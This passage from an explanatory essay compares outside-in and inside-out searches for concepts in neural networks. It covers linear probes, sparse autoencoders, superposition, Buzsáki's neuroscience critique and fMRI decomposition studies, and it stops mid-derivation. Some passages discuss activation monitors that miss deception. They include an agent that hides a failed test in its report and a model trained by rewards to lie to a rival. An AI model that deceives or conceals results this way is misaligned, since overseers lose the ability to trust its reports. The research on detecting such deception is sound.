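# Inside-out and outside-in discovery of concepts in neural networks

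## What does it mean to look for concepts inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers, billions of them in a large language model, until its outputs fit the examples. The builders design this process without choosing what the network learns, and nobody can tell what that is just by looking at the numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what networks have learned. Much of its work is looking for concepts, meaning categories such as "French text", "negation" or "a false statement" that a network might apply to its inputs, whether or not anyone has a word for them.

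Researchers look for concepts inside a neural network in two ways. Some pick a category and search the network for whatever matches it. Others break the network's activity into parts and then ask what the parts correspond to. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki saw the same choice in brain research and called the first approach "outside-in" and the second "inside-out".

### Activations and directions

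A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. Two numbers can specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three can specify a point in a room. Similarly, researchers treat a list of four thousand numbers as a point in a space with four thousand dimensions.

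A direction is an arrow in that space. To find how far an activation extends along it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 1) extends 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Every activation has such a score on every direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a single activation that could score high on "peak", "pyramid", "symmetry" and perhaps even "Matterhorn".

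The idea that a direction can correspond to a concept took hold in 2013, when researchers noticed that the lists of numbers representing words obeyed a rough arithmetic. "King" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender across words. Images show a similar pattern. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The activations for the separate pictures added up to roughly the activation for the combined one. Adding the pixels of the separate pictures did not approximate the combined picture, so the regularity comes from the network. Interventions also provide evidence. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model's answers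 shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

The general claim goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its strong form as

$$h(x) \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \alpha_3\phi_3 + \dots$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for an input $x$, each $\phi$ is a direction that stands for one concept, and each $\alpha$ is the strength of that concept on this input. The weak form says only that some concepts work like this.

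The strong form is false. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which cannot fit on a single straight line. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to disprove, because it covers only "some" concepts and its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore want every such claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. Their caution is reasonable, since results can vary with the dataset. GloVe, an early system for turning words into lists of numbers, got 75% of one set of "king is to queen" analogies right but less than 30% of a larger set.

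### Why not read single neurons?

The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, which is one number in the list. This sometimes works, but often it doesn't, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. In the image network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

The best-known explanation, from a study of very small networks called *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by having concepts share dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which one number represents two concepts. The number is +1 when an input contains only concept A and −1 when it contains only concept B, so later layers can tell them apart by the sign. The scheme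 fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is present. If each concept appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear together in one in ten thousand. Sharing therefore causes few errors when concepts are rare, but the number no longer represents a single concept.

A neuron can respond to several concepts even when the network is not crowded. Shi and colleagues also describe a case with only two concepts and two neurons, where the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so both neurons respond to both concepts. With or without crowding, it is better to look for directions than for individual neurons, since a concept's direction does not have to line up with any one neuron.

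Some recent work suggests that neurons are useful units for certain purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that would keep its verbs agreeing with their subjects ("the parents are") while they held all the other neurons at their average values. About 200 were enough for near-perfect agreement with the full model. That is about as few units as researchers need when they use the output of sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into parts. Arora and colleagues took neurons from inside a block of the network, at the point where it puts each number separately through a nonlinear function, so the individual numbers matter to the computation. When they used the block's output instead, the sets were about a hundred times larger. These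 results make neurons a useful unit for tracing how a model does a task, though they don't show that each of the 200 has one meaning.

### One model, two questions

In an outside-in search, researchers start with a concept, such as politeness, and look for where a language model represents it. They collect a few hundred requests, label each one polite or rude, run them through the model and record the activations. Then they look for a direction along which the polite requests lie further than the rude ones, for example by fitting a simple classifier called a linear probe. If they find one, they can use it to score the politeness of any new text.

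In inside-out discovery, researchers look for the distinctions a model makes among texts, without labeling the texts first. They run a large collection of text through the model, record the activations, and use a method such as a sparse autoencoder to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Then they look at which texts score high on each direction. One direction might be strong on apologies, another on letters to officials, and a third on "would you mind", but the method may not find a direction for politeness in general.

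In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the concept as an input to questions like "is the following name a basketball player?" and an output of questions like "what concepts predict engagement on news headlines?" The answer to the headline question may be a concept as ordinary as surprise, but it is still a discovery because the researchers could not have said beforehand that surprise was the answer.

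The choice of category can decide whether a search succeeds. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study of a small network that had learned to predict moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Researchers fitted probes to the network's activations to see whether it kept track of the board. The probes were right 62 to 75% of the time when classifying discs as black or white. Accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of the network's seven layers when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations contained the information in both tests, but the first test used an observer's categories, while the network had learned to predict moves for whoever was about to play.

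This matters little in a board game, but it matters more when developers build a monitor, a detector that reads a model's activations while it works and raises an alarm at some kind of misconduct. A monitor built on a category that the network does not use can miss the misconduct it was meant to catch. Even a category the network does represent may be the wrong one. For example, researchers have found signals in language models that track whether a statement is true, but these signals may not reliably detect deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, points out that deception depends on what the agent observed and on the context in which it spoke. An agent that reports three passed tests and leaves out a fourth that failed can deceive without saying anything false. The benchmark therefore treats falsification, concealment and equivocation as separate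 targets.

### Concept, feature and label

A concept that the network uses, a feature that a method extracts, and a label that somebody writes are different things, but they are easy to confuse.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts, and they allow for concepts that humans have no words for. A network can contain information about a concept without using it. For example, a probe can read politeness from the activations at some layer even if later layers don't use it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a two-part test from Freiesleben for whether a network uses a concept. Some part of the model must become active when instances of the concept appear, and changing that part must change the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim.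 At the lowest level, a decoder can extract a little information about the concept. At the highest, an explanation in terms of the concept correctly predicts what the network will do in cases that weren't used to build the explanation.

Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out a more basic confusion. People use the word both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the world that the direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it stands for the content. The narrow sense of "feature" avoids this confusion by covering only the vehicle.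 In this sense, a feature is one unit that a decomposition method has produced, together with its direction, before anyone has named it or established its content.

The label is somebody's answer to that question. There are too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Peng and colleagues describe showing the model some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, then asking what the first group has in common. To check the label, a language model can mark which new texts contain the concept, and the researchers compare its marks with the feature's actual values.

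The features a method finds, their labels and the concepts the network uses may not correspond. If a feature labelled "coffee" also activates on coffins, the label is wrong, though the feature may still track something definite, perhaps a sequence of letters. A feature can also have an accurate label but no effect on the network's later computation. And the network may rely on a concept for which the method found no feature.

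### Where a researcher's choices enter

Whichever way they work, researchers have decisions to make, and these enter at four points:

1. the inputs on which they record activations;
2. the form they allow a concept to take, for example one straight direction;
3. which of the results they examine;
4. the names they give to what they find.

An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. A language model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial in the test, then fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly backwards. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation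 scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. With an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could have learned to read either one. The mixed probes also had about twice as many examples, which complicates the comparison, and they may be reading a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it outright.

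Inputs also shape the results of inside-out work. Peng and colleagues give examples of labelled features from news headlines ("protests or actions of dissent" and "cats or cat-related topics") and from speeches in the US Congress ("postal reform" and "North Dakota or its communities").

Researchers often decide what form a concept takes simply by choosing a tool. A linear probe looks for a straight direction. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, usually assumes more. Shi and colleagues list its assumptions: concepts are straight directions, each is one-dimensional, only a few are active at a time, each sits within a single layer, and there is one definite set of them to recover. If a concept is actually a circle or some other curve, such a method may represent it as several separate features, each covering part of it.

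Researchers then have to choose which features to examine, since a dictionary for a large model can contain millions. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that picks out the thousand features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer. A feature outside the thousand, with a harmless description, could still contribute to deception. People who use probes also have to choose which layers to test and which categories to try.

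In outside-in work, researchers choose a concept's name before they record any activations, whereas in inside-out work they add it as the last step. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled a "borzoi detector", after the breed of dog, and note that such a description may reflect a subjective choice.

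## What did Buzsáki object to in neuroscience, and how well has the proposed remedy worked?

György Buzsáki has spent much of his career recording from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. In 2001 a prominent journal invited him to write a review. He wrote an essay criticizing the words neuroscientists use, and the journal rejected it. Nearly two decades later he submitted the same text again. Three of the four referees recommended publishing it with minor revisions, and it came out in 2020 as *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*. By then he had developed the argument into a book, *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019).

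Buzsáki objects that researchers start with a word such as attention, volition or imagination, and then look for the brain area or pattern of activity that goes with it. Most of these words come from philosophy and are far older than any method of recording from a neuron. In 1890, the psychologist William James famously listed attention, conception, imagination, reasoning, instinct, emotion and will. In Brain Inspired's *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)* (2026), a re-release of a 2020 podcast debate, Buzsáki says that whenever he shows an audience this list, everyone can pick out the item they work on. But the brain may not have a separate mechanism for each item.

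The words can also be mistaken for explanations. People say that we have memory because we remember, and that we remember because we have memory, so "memory" names both what needs explaining and its supposed explanation.

Buzsáki also objected that there were too many mental concepts to match to brain areas. A standard map divides the human cortex into 52 areas, but in 2001 he was reading papers on the brain basis of humour, combat, love, religious belief, moral judgment, spiritual transcendence and much else. He compared the result to the work of Franz Joseph Gall, who in the early nineteenth century assigned the mental faculties then in fashion to regions of the brain. Gall's list looks silly now, and Buzsáki wonders whether "decision making" will look any better in fifty years.

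### The greediness experiment

Buzsáki makes the point with an imaginary study in which researchers want to know which parts of the brain produce greediness. They scan people doing a task that is supposed to make them greedy, and find three areas where activity changes. If one of the three is the prefrontal cortex, which earlier work has tied to complex behaviour, the result confirms what everyone expected. If all three lie deep below the cortex, the result is surprising and therefore more interesting. The researchers can publish either result, and no outcome would have led them to conclude that greediness is the wrong thing to look for.

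Some of the problems are technical, and better experiments could solve them. Greedy people may breathe faster or tense their muscles, and the scanner may be picking that up. The changes might also come from signals arriving at the three areas rather than from anything the areas do themselves.

When researchers scan people's brains during a task meant to measure greediness, a critic can reply that the task measured avarice, selfishness or stinginess instead. Scans can't settle the dispute, because nobody agreed beforehand on what greediness was. Speakers of another language might not even have a word that covers the same behaviour. Buzsáki thinks that defining the term by a procedure doesn't help much. Researchers could define greediness as the number of coins a player takes from a shared pot. That would give them something definite to study, but it would be coin-taking, and its relation to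 greediness would be as uncertain as before.

He also considers a brute-force solution. An international project could map every behavioural term onto the brain and merge terms that map to the same place until only a short list remained. He doubts that this would be practical or a good use of limited resources.

### Fifty years of theta

A real example comes from Buzsáki's own field. The electrical activity of the hippocampus often rises and falls several times a second, in a rhythm neuroscientists call the theta oscillation. It is easy to record, and researchers wanted to know what an animal is doing when it appears.

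Buzsáki's mentor, Endre Grastyán, worked with cats and thought that theta accompanied the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, said that it accompanied voluntary movement. The first explanation concerned the brain's input and the second its output. As a student, Buzsáki tried to prove Vanderwolf wrong by finding theta in animals that were keeping still, but each time he was told that the animal was *planning* to move. Nobody could explain planning in terms of neurons, so the argument could not be resolved. Other researchers proposed attention, working memory, perception and many other terms, with proposals peaking in the 1970s. Buzsáki wrote that after half a century and hundreds of experiments, no term had been widely accepted.

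This failure is more interesting than the greediness case because the researchers started from a clear pattern in the brain rather than from a word, which seems like the right order. Starting from activity did not prevent the same kind of dispute, because when they asked what the pattern corresponded to, they still took their answers from the old vocabulary.

Buzsáki himself suggested that the theta rhythm might mark a broad class of behaviour rather than any specific one. Most of the behaviours that people had linked to theta are preparatory, such as exploring or approaching. Theta is absent during "consummatory" behaviours such as eating, drinking and grooming, and also during immobility and deep sleep.

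In the Brain Inspired debate, Buzsáki describes using this approach himself. In the 1970s, researchers were arguing about why an animal approaches a loudspeaker whose sound signals food. The animal might be treating the loudspeaker as food, or it might have acquired a new goal. Years of observation had not settled whether the behaviour was consummatory or preparatory. Buzsáki put an electrode in the hippocampus, saw theta, and within an hour considered the question settled.

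The electrode could settle the dispute only because earlier observers had sorted behaviours by eye and found which kind theta accompanied. Buzsáki credits the distinction to a 1906 book by the physiologist Charles Sherrington. The brain recording was useful because it helped him choose between two existing categories, but it did not produce a new one.

### A vocabulary with an error bar

The essay proposes that neuroscientists build their own vocabulary by starting with brain mechanisms and working out which descriptions of behaviour fit them. The terms should mean the same thing in every laboratory and language. To judge whether a description fits, neuroscientists need a measure of error that doesn't depend on how anyone defines a word.

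Buzsáki proposes to get this by recording many neurons at once. Take one of them and try to predict when it will fire from the animal's behaviour, for example from where a rat is standing. Then try to predict the same neuron's firing from the activity of all the others. The difference between the two predictions is the error of the behavioural description. He gives no formula, but for a neuron $i$ the idea amounts to

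$$E_i = A_i(\text{other neurons}) - A_i(\text{behaviour})$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy of a prediction. If position predicts the neuron with 50% accuracy and the other neurons predict it with 80%, then position misses something that affects the cell, perhaps a smell or the rat's past experience. Repeating this for every neuron gives a score for how well "position" describes what the whole group is doing.

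This would have improved on the arguments about theta, but the score only measures how much a description leaves out. Somebody still has to work out what is missing, for example by thinking of smell and testing it. The activity of neurons may also rise and fall together for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour, such as drowsiness, and this would widen the gap as well. In 2001 few laboratories could record enough neurons to try the method. Large-scale recording has since spread, and in the preface he wrote for publication, Buzsáki accepts the referees' point that technique alone will not rescue the field.

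When the podcast's host asked about progress on the new vocabulary, Buzsáki gave two examples. Memory, planning and imagination have separate textbook chapters, but the same hippocampal mechanisms seem to serve all three, so they may be one thing. Attention may be just a change in gain, meaning how strongly neurons respond to a given input. Running has a similar effect on gain, so he calls attention "internalized running speed". He added that he doesn't need new words as such, because old ones can take on better definitions, as "atom" did in physics. By 2020, nearly two decades of the programme had produced some promising proposals for merging old terms, but these fell well short of the vocabulary he had called for.

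### Meaning through action

The book goes further than the essay and makes a claim about how brain activity acquires meaning. Buzsáki explains it for general readers in Scientific American's *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World*. When somebody looks at a rose, neurons in the visual cortex change their firing. An experimenter can see both the rose and the firing and match them, but the rest of the brain has only the firing. It can't interpret that pattern unless it can compare the pattern with something else, just as someone who never learned Morse code can't read its dots and dashes.

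Buzsáki argues that neurons compare sensory input with the animal's own actions. When the brain's motor areas order a movement, they also send the sensory areas a signal called corollary discharge. Readers can check this by covering one eye and gently pressing the side of the other, which makes the page seem to jump. The page stays still when the eye moves normally because the visual system has then received the signal.

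On this view the brain starts with a huge stock of meaningless firing patterns, like a dictionary full of nonsense words, rather than a blank slate. A pattern acquires meaning when the action it leads to turns out to be useful. For example, a baby says "te-te", a parent hands over the teddy, and from then on the sound means the bear.

The main experiment in the article dates from 2008. Buzsáki and Eva Pastalkova, then a researcher in his laboratory, trained rats to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze to get water. Before each trip, the rat had to run in a wheel for 15 seconds. Neuroscientists call many hippocampal neurons place cells because they fire when an animal is in a particular place. A rat in a wheel stays in one place, so if the cells' firing depended only on location, a few should have fired throughout the run. None of the hundreds of cells did. They fired briefly,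 one after another, in a sequence that differed according to which arm the rat was about to choose, so the researchers could predict the choice from the start of the run.

So the same neurons could be called place cells, memory cells or planning cells, depending on what the experimenter had asked the rat to do. This strongly supports Buzsáki's suspicion of labels, since "place cell" partly described the experiment, but it gives weaker support to the idea that all meaning comes from action. In the debate, Poeppel objected that a brain must first be able to store things. Buzsáki replied that storage is useless without action, and that thinking counts as deferred action. If thinking counts as action, it is hard to say what evidence would go against the claim about meaning.

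This worry does not apply to one part of Buzsáki's proposal. He asks researchers who find a correlation between firing and behaviour to show that another part of the brain uses it. Interpretability researchers likewise distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.

### The reply from cognitive science

David Poeppel, who studies how the brain handles language, co-wrote a response published alongside the essay. In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) agree with Buzsáki that much research on brain and behaviour is bad, but disagree with him about why.

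Poeppel and Adolfi first object that Buzsáki has picked an easy target. Greed and volition belong to folk psychology, the everyday terms in which people explain one another's behaviour, and cognitive scientists have moved on from them. Researchers who study speech look in the brain for phonemes, syllables, morphemes and other small units, rather than for "language". Their evidence for these units comes from comparisons between languages, how children learn to talk, and the effects of brain injuries. Some of the units also have recognisable counterparts in neural recordings, but Poeppel and Adolfi see no reason why the neural evidence should outrank the rest. They want cognitive science and neuroscience to match up their lists of basic parts, and they expect both lists to change, just as physics had to revise its own concepts before it could be joined to chemistry.

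This is convincing for language, Poeppel's own subject, but it is less clear how far it extends. Another neuroscientist, Paul Cisek, submitted a question to the debate that cited Russell Poldrack's estimate that about 80% of today's psychological terms already existed in 1800. Cisek argued that researchers have subdivided the old categories but mostly kept them. Poeppel answered that the terms are hypotheses and that a different taxonomy might well emerge.

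Poeppel and Adolfi's next objection applies to any inside-out method. There are endless things to measure in a brain, and they argue that only knowledge from outside the brain can determine which are interesting. The barn owl, for example, can locate its prey in the dark by sound alone. Part of its brain contains nerve fibres of systematically varying length, so signals take different times to arrive. Someone who knows that the owl has to compare sounds at its two ears can see why these delays matter, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing to measure them without that knowledge. Poeppel and Adolfi also argue that outside knowledge is more than a stopgap until the mechanism is found. Buzsáki's book gives the "élan vital", a supposed life force, as an example of a term that molecular genetics made unnecessary. They respond that biologists had inferred the main principles of genetics from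 outward evidence long before anyone knew what a gene was made of.

Poeppel and Adolfi also find the same habit in Buzsáki's own writing. His book introduces a "good-enough brain" that acts fast, then describes a minority of highly active neurons with strong connections, and then says that this brain judges events quickly but imprecisely. They call this an "implementation sandwich" because the neural description sits between two psychological ones. They see another in his account of sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of hippocampal activity that he interprets as a way for the animal to explore its options. The physiology is detailed and careful, but the idea of "options" does not come from the shape of the ripples.

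Finally, Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that even a complete description of the hardware would be enough to explain its function. Biologists have had the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for years and still cannot derive its behaviour from it. In the best-known case, from 2017, Jonas and Kording took a microprocessor whose design engineers understand completely, simulated it running old video games, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found some that only *Donkey Kong* needed. Each of these performs some tiny operation that the game happens to require, so it would be a mistake to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Poeppel and Adolfi take the study to show that getting from hardware to function is impossible, extraordinarily difficult or a matter of luck.

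The chip study can be used against either approach, though. The experimenters chose the category "needed for *Donkey Kong*" before they looked, and it led them to an accurate but useless answer, as happened in the greediness experiment. The study is better evidence against the hope that unlimited measurement will make up for not knowing what to ask.

Buzsáki conceded a good deal in the debate. He said he had never meant that researchers could study a brain without any prior ideas and discover the right terms, and he blamed the old essay for giving that impression. Every experimenter brings preconceptions. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist who sent in another question, challenged him to rewrite a sentence from his book, about toolmakers imagining a tool before they make it, using only neurons and circuits. Buzsáki did not try. He still held that brain mechanisms should take priority when they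 conflict with psychological terms, whereas Poeppel wants to give priority to neither.

The one example Buzsáki and Poeppel share shows how little they still disagreed. Listeners have to divide continuous speech into pieces, and brain rhythms may do this. Buzsáki pointed out that physiologists had discovered the rhythms without thinking about language, while Poeppel pointed out that nobody would have connected them to speech without already knowing that speech has to be divided.

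### Studies that began from activity

A better test of this would use research that really did start from activity. Some functional MRI research does, because scans produce large tables of numbers that researchers can break into parts before deciding what the parts are. A scanner tracks changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue, called voxels. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it may mix several groups that respond to quite different things.

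Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, played 165 two-second sounds to ten people and measured the responses of 11,065 voxels in and around the auditory cortex. They put the results in a table $D$, with a row for each sound and a column for each voxel, and looked for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

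$$D \approx RW$$

$R$ holds the response of each "component" to each sound, and $W$ holds the contribution of each component to each voxel. The algorithm had no information about what the sounds were or where in the brain the voxels lay. (Sparse autoencoders are relatives of this kind of factorisation.)

The numbers alone do not pick out one answer. For any invertible matrix $T$,

$$RW = (RT)(T^{-1}W)$$

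so a different set of components, $RT$, fits the data exactly as well. The researchers therefore had to add an assumption. When independent quantities mix, the mixture tends to look more like a bell curve than its ingredients do. They reasoned that the components whose weights look *least* like a bell curve are probably the unmixed ones. Two algorithms based on this idea gave very similar results.

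Six components explained more than 80% of the variation that was repeatable from scan to scan. Four mostly reflected simple properties of sound, such as frequency. The fifth responded to speech, as strongly to foreign speech as to English. The sixth responded to music. Of the 30 sounds that produced its strongest responses, listeners had classed 28 as music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

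The researchers began with 280 everyday sounds. People recruited online weeded out those that were hard to recognise and rated how often they heard the rest, and the researchers kept the 160 most familiar. They then added five clips of foreign speech by hand to separate the sound of speech from its meaning. People also supplied the names for the components when online participants sorted the sounds into 11 categories and the researchers checked which category each component matched. The results barely changed with random subsets of 100 sounds, so they did not depend on any particular clip. But because the screening had removed sounds that people found hard to recognise, the experiment had a poor chance of revealing any part of the auditory cortex that responds to a kind of sound nobody has a name for.

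Norman-Haignere and colleagues then tested two of the component names. They cut speech and music into pieces 30 milliseconds long and shuffled them, which preserves the fine detail and destroys the larger structure. In eight of the original listeners, the speech component responded less to shuffled speech and the music component less to shuffled music. This was an ordinary outside-in experiment with categories fixed in advance, but the decomposition had suggested which categories to use.

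Later work has mostly supported the speech and music components, but it suggests that the list of components may not be final. *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues, 2022) used electrodes inside the skull and found the speech and music populations again, along with one that responds to singing but not to speech or instrumental music. The 2015 paper had warned that the number of components would depend on the scanner's resolution, the noise and the range of sounds. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks*, which used recordings inside the skull from 18 patients, instead classified most regions as shared between speech and music in the high-frequency band. However, the study counted a region as shared if it contained a mixture of speech-only and music-only sites, so the result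 is compatible with separate, neighboring populations.

In vision, the same approach found a less expected category, food. Researchers already knew of areas that respond to faces, places, bodies and words, and according to MIT they had discovered most of them by looking for them. In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) used existing scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs, and decomposed the responses of each person's visual cortex separately. They got about 20 components per person, five of which were consistent across people. To name these five, they looked at the 25 photographs that produced the strongest response in each. The photographs for four of the components showed the familiar categories of scenes, faces, text and bodies, and those for the fifth showed food.

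They then tested whether the component was responding to food itself or to visual properties common in food, which tends to be warm in colour, rounded and rich in texture. After they statistically removed the effect of such properties, the component's response still had a correlation of 0.58 with how prominent people judged the food in a picture to be. They also trained a model to predict the component's response and ran it on 1.2 million other images. The thousand images with the highest predicted responses all contained food.

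Here other people had chosen the photographs, which came from a Microsoft collection of common objects in everyday settings. To check whether any well-represented category would produce its own component, Khosla and colleagues repeated the analysis on equal numbers of pictures from nine categories, including clocks, giraffes, trucks and aeroplanes. Only faces and food produced strongly selective components. This is good evidence that the food component is not just an artefact of the collection, although, as they acknowledge, no analysis can find a category missing from the pictures.

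This result is partly a success for inside-out research. Kanwisher and a colleague had tested for food selectivity in 1999 and rejected it. They probably missed the response because neurons that respond to food share voxels with other neurons. The food component's correlation with food ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.41 for the voxels that weighted most heavily on it, while for faces there was hardly any difference. So some of the success came from unmixing the voxels, and researchers looking for food selectivity might also have found it if they had unmixed them first.

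Khosla and colleagues' method also relied on assumptions. They first tried the 2015 approach and got components with both positive and negative responses, which made little sense for this part of the brain, so they switched to a method that allows only positive numbers. That choice was reasonable, but it assumed what a component ought to look like, based on what they already knew about the visual system.

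In 2019 Rubin and colleagues went further, using recordings from individual neurons in mice. They examined how the patterns of activity were related to one another without using measurements of the animals' behaviour, and recovered structure that corresponded to position and head direction. They did not choose stimuli in the usual sense, though they still decided where to record and what space the mice could explore. Naming the variables is also more constrained than in the MRI studies. If the patterns form a closed ring, the variable behind them probably returns to its starting point, as a direction does. But researchers still have to compare the patterns with the mouse's behaviour to find out that the variable is head direction.

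All three studies fit Poeppel and Adolfi's sandwich. People picked the inputs or the setting, an algorithm found the parts, and people named the parts by comparing them with something they already understood. The studies also partly support Buzsáki, because the algorithm revived a category that a direct search had discarded, and the parts it found could have failed to match any familiar word. That they did match is a little awkward for him, since speech, music, faces and food are ordinary categories. But his complaint was about attention, volition and imagination, and showing people photographs of food reveals little about those.

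### From brains to artificial networks

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite Buzsáki's book among frameworks from neuroscience, but they recommend David Marr's, in which researchers ask what a system computes, then by what procedure, and then with what physical parts. Buzsáki rejects Marr's framework as outside-in. He and colleagues want researchers studying deception in AI systems to ask what counts as deception and what function it serves, as well as which circuits carry it out. They think the questions about definition and function have had too little attention.

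In the article and the debate, Buzsáki's remarks about artificial networks are about how engineers build them. He objects that the networks start as blank slates and that new learning can erase what they learned before. He does not discuss sparse autoencoders there, so what follows is an analogy.

Much of the comparison between neuroscience and neural networks holds up. A voxel that mixes signals from several populations of neurons resembles an artificial neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars. In both fields, researchers try to separate the components by assuming something about what they look like, and usually name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. As with theta oscillations, a feature can be well defined and still be given a series of plausible names.

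Researchers have much better access to artificial networks than to brains. They can record every unit, run the same text as often as necessary, and change any number to see what happens. Buzsáki's measure of error would also become simpler. A unit's inputs determine its value exactly, so researchers would not need to estimate how predictable it is, and any failure to predict it would be a fault in the description. Still, Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor is a reason not to expect too much from this access, since they had the same kind.

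The inputs are a harder problem. A brain is active in the dark and during sleep, and Buzsáki strongly emphasises the patterns it generates by itself, but a language model computes nothing until somebody gives it text. The features of a sparse autoencoder therefore reflect the researchers' choice of text as well as the model, much as the components in the auditory study reflected the 165 recognisable sounds used.

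Standard sparse autoencoders take little account of action. They are trained to reconstruct activations, not to find the directions that affect what the model does next. The researcher can see both the text and the feature, just as the experimenter could see both the rose and the firing, and may match them in a way that the rest of the network does not. Researchers can check this by steering, which shows what changes when they strengthen a feature. But in Buzsáki's account, the system itself acts, and its patterns gain meaning from the consequences it experiences. Language models that work as agents do act and then read the results, so activations from those sessions would fit his account better than activations from text that somebody else wrote.

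## How do researchers find a concept they chose in advance, and what can they miss?

Once researchers have recorded a language model's activations on polite and rude requests, they can compute a direction from them in a few lines of code. The usual methods return a direction whether or not the network uses the category. Choosing the category and the examples is much harder, as is finding out what the direction means.

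### From examples to a direction

The most common tool is the linear probe. Give each request a label $y$, which is 1 for polite and 0 for rude, and call its activation $h$. The probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a direction and $b$ is a single number. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $p$ can serve as the probability that the request is polite. For example, the activation (3, 1) extends 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If $b$ is −2, then $p = \sigma(0.6)$, or about 0.65, and the probe leans towards "polite".

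Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Statisticians call this logistic regression. The network itself does not change. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on requests that they kept out of the training set. If there are more than two categories, each gets its own direction and the probe picks the one with the highest score.

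The difference of means is even simpler, and it is a common way to compute a contrastive direction. With a set $A$ of polite requests and a set $B$ of rude ones,

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} h_i$$

Subtracting the average activation for rude requests from the average for polite ones picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose one number in the activation tracks politeness and another tracks length. Polite requests tend to be longer, so they might average (1, 2) while rude ones average (0, 0). The difference is then (1, 2), which points more towards length than towards politeness. A linear probe has the same weakness, since it will use length whenever length helps separate the examples. Researchers can write pairs of requests that differ only in politeness, but to do so they have to know what else might differ.

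Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know whether a network's answers depend on a concept. Take a network that classifies photographs. Does its score for "zebra" depend on stripes? Their method collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations at one layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$. For each zebra photograph $x$, the method then computes

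$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

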